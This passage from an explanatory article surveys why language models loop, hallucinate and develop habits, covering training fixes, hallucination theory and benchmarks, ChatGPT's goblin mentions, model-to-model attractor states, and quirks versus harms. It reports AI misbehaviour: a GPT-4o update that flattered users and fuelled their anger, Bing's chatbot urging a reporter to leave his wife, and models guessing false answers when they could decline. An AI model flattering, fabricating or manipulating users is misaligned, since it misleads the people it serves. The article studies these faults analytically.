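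A newer method, Antidoom from the company Liquid AI, finds the point where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer a different token there. Lazaridis and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 prompts, 181 of which had caused loops. After training, none did, but the answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the length limit without finishing. Longer training brought some loops back and sharply lowered six of seven scores on other abilities.

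### Editing single neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues' own method changes a few parts of the network without any training. They noticed that Gemma 4 models often looped when asked for long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41.

Each neuron in these models adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal state, in proportion to how active it is. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to a recorded loop. They then removed the strongest contributors, or reversed the sign of their output so that they subtracted their pattern. In the 26-billion-parameter model they switched off "experts", which are larger sub-networks that the model uses only for some tokens. They chose the final edits by testing them on complete answers, then tried those edits on reworded prompts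 and two new lists.

| Model | Edit | Loops on the prompts used to choose it | Loops on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1 neuron reversed | 13 → 0 of 128 | 6 → 4 of 96 |
| E2B | 1 reversed, 1 amplified | 13 → 0 of 128 | 6 → 1 of 96 |
| E4B | 3 neurons removed | 14 → 2 of 128 | 18 → 2 of 96 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 of 128 | 13 → 3 of 96 |
| 26B | 3 experts removed | 10 → 3 of 128 | 9 → 6 of 96 |

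The single-neuron edit worked perfectly only on the prompts used to find it. On other prompts, it prevented five loops and caused three new ones. The two-neuron edit did better but made E2B's lists less complete. The results for E4B and 31B are stronger, but every loop on the other prompts came from a reworded version of an original prompt, so it is unclear whether the edits help with other tasks.

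The edits don't show that loops come from particular neurons either. For 26B, and for E2B when it reasoned before answering, random edits of the same size did about as well. The neuron rankings also changed from one loop to the next. For two loops from the same prompt, the 100 most important neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B.

### What a successful remedy reveals about the cause

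If changing the decoding method ends a loop, the model must have given some probability to a continuation outside the loop that the old method didn't choose. This doesn't show whether the model's probabilities were right. Suppose two models each give a 60% probability to repeating the previous line. One is writing a song, where people repeat the line 60% of the time, and the other is writing a report, where people repeat it 1% of the time. Both models loop under greedy decoding and stop looping under sampling, but only the second has learned the wrong probability.

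Welleck and colleagues conclude from the success of their new loss that the ordinary loss is a primary cause of repetition. This doesn't follow, because the added term would reduce repetition even in a model that had learned the data perfectly. They also cite the fact that the model's most probable next word had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word people wrote. Even a perfect model could show this gap, because the most probable word is usually a common one.

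Sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1 is a better test, because it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. In Chen and Wang's experiment, this removed all of Llama-3.1-8B's endless loops, so those loops depended on the decoding settings. Qwen3-4B still looped until it reached the length limit in 24 of 360 texts (about 7%). People asked for a table or a list would almost never do that, so these loops must come from the model's own probabilities, though the test can't identify which stage of training caused them.

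A loop can also hide a different problem. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 up to about 8,000 tokens to reason and answer on its three most troublesome lists. Their edit cut the number of loops from 26 to 12 in 48 attempts, but the number of attempts in which the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26. They suspect the model can't recall some of the facts, such as the title of a particular television episode, and preventing repetition doesn't supply them.

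## What stronger models do when they are uncertain

When a small language model runs out of facts for a list, it usually repeats earlier entries. A larger model is more likely to add entries that are plausible but false, which researchers call hallucinations. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats both as fallback behaviours, which are what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue.

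### Lists that run out of answers

The main test has 95 trivia questions phrased as the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". No question has more than 15 correct answers, so a model that continues to 25 has to repeat itself or write something false. An answer counts as correct or false the first time it appears and as a repetition after that. In one example, a model asked for 25 planets in the solar system listed the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then cycled through the last four for the remaining 12 entries. An answer can therefore count as a hallucination even if it names something real, because it doesn't belong in the list.

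Ivgi and colleagues also used 100 list questions based on Wikipedia, the same kind of question about people who don't exist, and biographies of 125 people ranging from obscure to famous. They tested three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo and Llama, mostly with greedy decoding. The eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, give the cleanest comparison of sizes because they were trained on the same data.

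Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers, repeated themselves less and made more false statements. On the questions about fictitious people, false answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and no Pythia model declined to answer. Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion training tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mostly repeated itself. With further training, it gave more correct answers and more false ones.

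Training on instructions also reduced repetition and increased false answers. The share of false answers almost doubled in the OLMo and Llama families, except in Llama 3 70B. The instruction-trained version of that model gave fewer answers of every kind, because it more often ended the list early or changed the subject, and the share of its answers that were false stayed about the same.

Ivgi and colleagues place a stage between repetition and invention in which a model varies a pattern, for instance by listing web addresses that differ in one letter. The evidence for this stage is weaker because they couldn't count such text as they counted repeated and false answers. Instead, they divided the number of different tokens in each biography by its length. Wikipedia biographies typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Scores for weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while scores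 for stronger models' biographies fell more slowly. So stronger models keep their wording varied for longer, but the score can't show a separate stage.

Within a single output, the order is reversed. Models usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, and finally repeated themselves. For example, Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with correct facts, then added parents and brothers that failed a check against Wikipedia. It went on to restate her films in new sentences and finally repeated whole passages. Ivgi and colleagues found that this order was very unlikely to arise by chance for every model and dataset they tested (p < 10⁻⁸).

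However, the task itself produces part of the order. A repetition can't come before the answer it repeats, but the random orders used for comparison allowed this. And once a model has named all the correct answers, only false ones and repetitions are left. The tendency for false answers to come before repetitions is more informative, because a model could start repeating as soon as it had one answer to copy.

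### A visible fault exchanged for a hidden one

Suppose a model has already named the five colours of the Olympic rings but must continue the list. It gives each of those five a probability of 12% and spreads the other 40% evenly over ten wrong colours. Greedy decoding repeats one of the five. Sampling writes a wrong colour 40% of the time, and neither method can add a new correct colour.

Raising the temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, give more false answers and give fewer correct ones. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling sometimes misses a correct answer that greedy decoding would have chosen. For example, if the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling misses it almost half the time. Nucleus sampling had the same effects.

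A reader can see that a list contains "blue" six times without knowing the answer, but must know it to notice that "orange" is wrong. Software can also count repetitions without knowing any facts. Most of the tests of remedies for loops counted repetitions, so they would have missed a change from repetition to wrong answers. Ivgi and colleagues did not test repetition penalties, but a penalty on reused words leaves a model with the same two options, to write something new or to stop.

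### Whether uncertainty is the cause

Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through their choice of questions and did not measure it inside the models. They point out that a model's probabilities may not reflect its uncertainty, because once a fallback behavior starts, the model can assign very high probability to the tokens that continue it.

The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. Text that opens with "The following 25 colors" normally continues with a list of 25, so a good predictor will write one even when it is uncertain. When the researchers removed the number, larger Pythia models still repeated themselves less than smaller ones (an average of 9.7 repetitions versus 16.4) and gave more false answers (6.2 versus 2.9), so the number can't be the whole explanation. But models without instruction training rarely end a text, so they still had to write something.

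"Uncertainty" is also an odd word for the planet example, where the model had already given every correct answer but didn't stop. The biographies are better evidence, because the instruction stays the same and only the person's fame changes. Models recalled more facts about well-known people, and the shift from repetition to invention was clearest for the most obscure people. These counts are noisy, though, because GPT-3.5 checked the facts. In the paper's own example, it marked the statement that *The Orphanage* is a film as correct the first time and false the second.

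Larger models may repeat names less often because they have learned more names that would fit the list, so a name they have already used is less often the most probable next entry.

Instructions to stop did not help much. When the prompt included three short lists that ended when there were no more answers, Pythia and OLMo models still gave more than seven false answers on average, while Llama models changed the subject much more often. Nearly all the instruction-trained models gave even more false answers when told to list only facts they were sure of. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallbacks are unavoidable in current models, but Llama 3 70B seems to be a counterexample, since stopping early avoids both faults.

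The study did not test conversation. Its results probably apply to requests for facts, such as the list of constellations that a small Gemma model padded with "Volans". We can infer little from them about replies to a message like "Thinking of you this week", which has many acceptable replies that don't depend on a fact the model may not know. Weak models also don't always repeat themselves. In 2015, Vinyals and Le's model, trained on subtitles, made up a name and a year of birth.

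### Why prediction and grading favour guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such errors arise when models are trained to predict text, even if the text contains no falsehoods, and persist because of how developers grade models.

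The first half of the argument links writing to a yes-or-no task. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. With *V* as the number of true statements,

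share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the test sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ is the difference between the probability the model puts above the threshold and the share of real text found there.

The bound follows from limiting each kind of sorting error separately. Twice the share sorted wrongly equals the share of true text at or below the threshold plus the share of false statements above it. The model assigns each false statement above the threshold a probability of more than 1/*E*, so their share can't exceed their total probability under the model. The share of true text at or below the threshold differs by at most δ from the probability the model assigns to all statements there. Those statements are the remaining false ones and at most *V* true ones, each with a probability of no more than 1/*E*. Twice the share sorted wrongly is therefore at most the probability the model assigns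 to all false statements, plus *V*/*E* and δ.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model misclassifies the true date. The true date makes up half the test, so the classification error is 0.5, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

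Maximum likelihood training keeps δ small. If the model assigned too much or too little total probability to outputs above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would lower the loss. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it predicts text badly.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model can't have learned. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how many others never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Their theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the data grow. With δ at zero, the minimum error rate it guarantees for the birthdays is only about 7.7% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and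 that each can be written in only one way.

Grading also rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" would. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and the tenth may still rate "I don't know" below a partly false answer.

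Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) For a model that is 70% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it would do better to decline. They want this scoring in the main benchmarks because one test can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. They think one test could, however, correct a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly", since dropping the word wouldn't lower scores on other tests.

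The results of Ivgi and colleagues fit the first half of this account, because models without instruction training already invented facts. The second half is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which different grading reduced guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), another cause is that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn this preference. If so, developers would have to change those ratings as well as the benchmarks.

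Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and others that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and others count any mismatch with the true answer, so "I don't know" would also be a hallucination.

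### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The measure leaves out lucky guesses and includes wrong answers that a model had good grounds to give, so it isn't strictly a rate of guessing, though it is usually read as one.

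The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can estimate what a user would see from the two published figures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Correct, share of all questions | 59% | 65% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 5% | 17% |
| Partial or not attempted | 37% | 17% |

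Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, which shows that small models can lack knowledge without repeating text or inventing answers.

Rates can also change quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for that model in November 2025. Google's later models have rates of 4% and 11%. The newer test uses harder questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is very large.

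Grading has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the firm's main index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. Because of the hallucination weight, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's figures raises its expected index by answering one more question only if the answer has more than about a 58% chance of being right.

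In 2015, dialogue models had the opposite fault and output "I don't know" far too often. The same probabilities can produce either fault, depending on how the reply is chosen. Suppose a model is asked for an obscure person's birthday, and it gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and spreads the other 95% evenly over 365 dates. A search for the most probable reply returns "I don't know", because each date has only about 0.26%. Sampling gives a date 95% of the time. Greedy decoding also gives a date, because it chooses one word at a time, and the dates in March together have about 8%, which makes "March" a more probable first word than "I".

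In both cases, the output doesn't depend on whether the model has learned the birthday. To make it depend on this, developers have to reward "I don't know" on the questions that this particular model would otherwise get wrong.

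## Affectionate and repetitive habits in current assistants

Assistants released in 2025 and 2026 also have odd habits. ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, Claude told users to go to sleep when it was morning, and pairs of Claude models drifted into thanking each other and writing about cosmic unity. These habits seem related to the 2015 prototype's "I love you", but the prototype had only learned to predict people's replies. Current assistants have also gone through post-training, which can create a habit or strengthen an existing one.

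### Tracing a habit to a stage of training

A developer can look for the habit in the base model (the model before post-training). If the base model mentions goblins as often as the finished assistant does in the same conversations, imitation is enough to explain the mentions. The developer can also save copies of the model during reward training and count how often the habit appears in each copy's output. A steady rise suggests that the rewards encourage the habit. Anyone with access to the training text can check whether the habit reflects how common certain phrases are in that text, as it did with "Thanks" and "I love you" in email.

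All three tests can mislead. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as phrasing that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. Greedy decoding alone can produce such an excess even when a model has learned to imitate human text accurately, as it could with replies that begin with "I". The count therefore has to use random sampling at a temperature of 1.

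Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers again train the model by maximum likelihood, this time on example answers, some of which other models wrote. A habit missing from the base model may therefore come from those examples rather than from any reward.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-traced habit, ChatGPT's frequent mention of goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later, staff noticed that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

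OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the clustering alone is weak evidence about training, because a base model told to write like a playful nerd would probably mention more goblins too. OpenAI found stronger evidence by comparing outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

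The habit also grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. For example, if mentions doubled from 10% to 20% of answers with the instructions, they might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers without them.

A reward had made mentions of goblins and gremlins frequent, and maximum likelihood training then helped to keep them frequent. OpenAI describes a loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become example answers for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5's examples contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

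This is good evidence for a post-training cause, but OpenAI didn't report how often the base model mentioned goblins, and it didn't retrain a model with only the reward removed. Its remedy both removed the reward and filtered the examples, so a later decline couldn't show how much each contributed.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI suspects a cause for an earlier episode of flattery but has not traced it in the same way. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting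 flattery.

Comparing the versions supports a post-training cause, because updates of this kind consist of new post-training. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the rollback undid all the changes at once. It also doesn't show that post-training created the tendency to flatter. If the main reward was limiting flattery, the tendency already existed, and OpenAI doesn't say where it came from.

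The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The trial and the new reward both relied on users' approval, so they had the same weakness.

Flattery may come from preference models as well as from human approval. Developers often train these models to predict which answers people will prefer, then use the predictions as rewards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested whether such models favour certain surface features more than people do. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the models rewarded. The paper traces part of the problem to the preference models' training data.

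Unlike a stock reply such as "Thanks!", which fits any message, flattery requires the assistant to endorse the user's particular opinion. Its frequency also varies by subject. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and it found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

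### Advice to go to sleep

*Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude telling them to rest over several months. Claude often repeated the advice within a conversation, and one user regularly received it at about 8:30 in the morning. Nobody has established why Claude did this. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models.

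Outside experts offered three guesses, each of which predicts something different.

| Guess | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Claude repeats what people write in similar situations | The base model gives the same advice in the same conversations |
| Hidden instructions from the developer prompt the advice | The habit disappears when the model runs without them |
| The conversation is close to the maximum length the model can process | The advice becomes more common as that limit approaches |

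The article reports no such checks. The mistakes about the time don't help choose between the guesses, because a model that has no access to a clock will get the time wrong whatever made it mention sleep. The number of complaints can't be turned into a rate either, because nobody has published how many long conversations ended without the advice.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing tests of the new model, Anthropic reports connecting two copies of the model and telling them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-silence. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness"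 appeared an average of 96 times per transcript and "love" 53 times, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into). It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a task or role. When the two copies could end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, usually with thanks but before the spiritual stage. The requirement to keep going therefore matters, as it did for the models that had to list 25 colours in the Olympic rings.

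According to Anthropic, the state emerged without intentional training. It could still be a side effect of the rewards, like the goblins, which OpenAI didn't intend either. The overall frequency of phrases in conversation is unlikely to explain it, because "consciousness" isn't a common word there. But the word could be common in the kind of text the model was continuing. Stories about two machines talking freely may well turn to consciousness, and a good predictor would continue in the same way.

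The end state changed from one Claude model to the next. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports results from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model.

| Model | Characteristic end state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
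| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

In these tests, bliss disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. But Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen report it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026). They ran five 60-message conversations for each of seven models and used a language model to sort the text into six phases. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

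Differing definitions of bliss probably explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic describes it as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also count quieter meditative text and very short symbolic exchanges, some of which Anthropic might have classed as ordinary emoji endings.

Other models have different end states. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and subtracted the average for the topic. By this measure, each model's final messages tended to be close to one another and separate from other models' final messages, whatever the topic.

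To measure this, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the eight scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. But the formula can't give less than 1, and two models with identical end points would score 2, so the lower scores are weak evidence of separation. Two other results are more convincing. The models returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated some debates, and they still separated when both sides had neutral roles.

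### What could push a conversation towards bliss

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to repeatedly copying an image. Someone had ChatGPT reproduce a picture hundreds of times, and small distortions accumulated until every person in it was a caricature. Similarly, each copy of Claude may reply a little more warmly than the other just did. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the sixtieth would be almost 18 times as effusive as the first. This explains how a slight bias could come to dominate a conversation, but not which stage of training produced the bias.

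Training for a warm and agreeable manner is an obvious possible cause of these habits, but post-training doesn't make everything a model writes more positive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world before and after post-training. The base model's answers were close to the human range, while the post-trained model rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive. This result comes from one pair of models, and a questionnaire is very different from a free conversation.

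The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* comes closer to testing the stages of training. Its experiment used versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points in post-training and had copies talk to each other for 30 turns from five opening prompts.

| Stage | What the conversations turned into |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | All five repeated the same messages word for word, mostly polite offers of help |
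| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Varied topics, including programming tutorials and fantasy stories |
| Early reinforcement learning | Detailed discussions of physics and biology |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Four of five shrank to lines such as "I listen. I wait. I am." |

On this evidence, the meditative style grew during reward training, while the stock phrases came from fine-tuning on examples. But the evidence includes only five conversations per version, and the author found no single end state in the released OLMo models. A reader commenting on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compressed the conversation files, which shrink more the more repetitive they are. Files from fine-tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model shrank by a factor of 17 to 54, and files from later stages by 15 to 17. This agrees with the author's impression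 that word-for-word loops declined after fine-tuning.

The author suspects that a long, strange conversation pushes the model back towards the behaviour of its base model. The test can't confirm this, because the reported conversations all come from models that had already started post-training. If the theory is right, the base model should produce similar end states.

A user can also leave a model with nothing to respond to. According to Anthropic, when a user repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview only the word "hi", its replies showed confusion for about seven turns. It then made up serial stories, number facts or newsletters for 50 to 100 turns, and eventually its replies shrank to single emoji or "hi". It behaved like the stronger models that filled a list with made-up items before repeating themselves, although its inventions did no harm.

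### How rewards can bring stock replies back

Post-training can also make answers more alike without creating a recognisable tic. One explanation is typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct.

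A small calculation shows what such a preference could do. Let p(r) be the probability of a reply *r* before reward training, and suppose the raters' preference adds α log p(r) to its reward. Common training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. The best trade-off between reward and penalty makes the new probability of a reply proportional to

p(r) × exp(reward / β)

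For replies of equal quality, this is proportional to

p(r)^(1 + α/β)

Reward training then acts like a lower temperature built into the model. When α equals β, the exponent is 2. The email "Thinking of you this week" illustrates the size of this effect.

| Reply | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 6% | 37% |
| "I love you" | 4% | 16% |
| All 180 specific replies | 90% | 46% |

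Random sampling would produce a stock reply 10% of the time before reward training and more than half the time afterwards. The habit would then appear in the base model, grow during reward training and follow phrase frequency, so all three tests would be positive. The habit would need both stages to become noticeable. In practice, raters might well mark "Thanks!" down as unhelpful, which would weaken the effect.

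Automated raters may have the same preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a language model used as a judge prefers text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text the model prefers as a judge. Developers therefore can't assume that replacing human raters with a model will remove the bias.

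### How much variety is lost

Yang and colleagues found that post-training left Llama models with fewer plausible next tokens. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, while direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. After preference optimisation, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test each got answers that all meant the same thing.

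Reading that range as a loss overstates the problem, because the questions in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions, and a model that knows the truth should give the same answer each time. Giving the same answer is more of a fault when the request is for a story or a name. The OLMo conversations also became more varied after training on pairs of answers, so the effect can depend on whether one measures variety across repeated answers to a question or within a long conversation.

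*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's output can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either error. One would expect this from maximum likelihood, which penalises both errors.

Lost variety can also slow later training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If every attempt at a problem follows the same approach, a better one never comes up, so the rewards can't make it more likely.

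Different companies' models may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that they do so on open-ended requests. Its main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", and it described the models' answers as falling into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example. They plotted the answers, clustered them, and labelled each by what it compared time to, and none of these methods supported the two clusters.

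Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles advice about taxes, even if two people write them independently. Some similarity remained after accounting for this, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't settle whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which contradicts the original paper's claim that only changes to training would help. Comparing the models with people who answer the same prompts would show how much of the similarity is specific to models.

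### Assistants that write as users

A closer modern counterpart to the 2015 prototype would be a model trained on people's own messages, without rewards. One could count its stock replies under both random sampling and a search for the most probable reply. Anthropic ran a looser test, in which ordinary assistants imitated users. One copy of a model received a description of a user and a summary of each message the user sent in a programming session, and wrote the messages out in full. Another copy then tried to pick out the real transcript.

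More capable models were better at telling the two apart, and this ability improved faster than the ability to write convincing messages. Claude Mythos Preview imitated users' typos, long file names and abrupt commands, while Claude Haiku 4.5 often mistook such details for signs of AI writing. The results show that post-trained assistants don't write quite like their users. The results provide little evidence about stock replies, because the summaries specified what each message should say.

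### One phenomenon or several

Ko and Geiping discuss a proposal that would explain several of these habits. Under this proposal, post-training only partly defines the assistant's character, and when no human directs the conversation, the model falls back on whatever its training reinforced most. This could also explain advice to sleep near the end of a long session, and it resembles Greg Corrado's remark about common phrases as a safe bet.

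The goblins fit this account badly because they appeared in answers to ordinary questions, where the user had made the topic clear. Flattery doesn't fit well either, since it depends closely on what the user has said. The end states require a partner that replies in the same tone.

The best-documented cases all involve feedback, which can enlarge habits that have different origins. In a repetition loop, each copied sentence makes the next more likely. In a conversation between two copies of Claude, each message may amplify the last. In the goblin case, one model's output became training text for another.

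The habits probably have more than one cause, since they did not disappear together. In Anthropic's tests, spiritual bliss was gone from Claude by the 4.5 generation, but users were still complaining in May 2026 that Claude was telling them to go to bed.

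## How a quirk differs from a harmful output

Google's Smart Reply prototype and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both produced unsolicited declarations of love. Smart Reply suggested "I love you" as a response to almost any email. Daily Mail's *Google tweaked its Smart Reply feature* (2018) quotes a Google product director on the problem: "You don't want to respond that to your boss." According to The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), Bing told the reporter Kevin Roose "out of nowhere" that it loved him, then tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

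Smart Reply's suggestion was a quirk, meaning an odd, recurrent output that is out of place but does little or no damage where it occurs. Bing's declaration came closer to harm, although its message was much the same. Whether an output is harmful therefore depends on what it says, who receives it and when, how bad the result could be and whether anyone can undo it, whether the user can see the fault, and whether a person approves the text before it goes out.

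Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about suggested email replies for *I Can't Reply with That*. One raised the case of a program suggesting "that's great news" in reply to an email about a death. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks were safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who ran the test judged that the mistake could have been fatal.

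| Output | Words taken alone | Possible damage | Can the user see the fault? | Does a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" for an email from the boss | Kind | Embarrassment, which an apology can repair | Yes | Yes |
| "That's great news" for an email about a death | Kind | Distress to the user, and to the sender if it goes out | Yes | Yes |
| Bing's declaration of love | Kind | Distress, or a decision about a marriage | Usually | No |
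| Siri's alarm | Neutral | Death | No | No |

Requiring users to approve a suggested reply before it is sent protects the recipient more than the user. Robertson and colleagues distinguish direct harm to a user who sees an unsuitable suggestion from indirect harm to the person who receives it. A grieving user has already read "that's great news" by the time she can reject it. Clicking a suggestion usually opens a draft that needs a second click to send, but some interviewees had assumed that the first click would send it.

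### Replies that were common but unfit

Kannan and colleagues recognised that a reply can be very common in email and still be unfit to suggest. They gave four examples.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor grammar or spelling | "your the best!" |
| Too familiar for many situations | "thanks hon!" |
| Too informal for the product | "yup, got it thx" |
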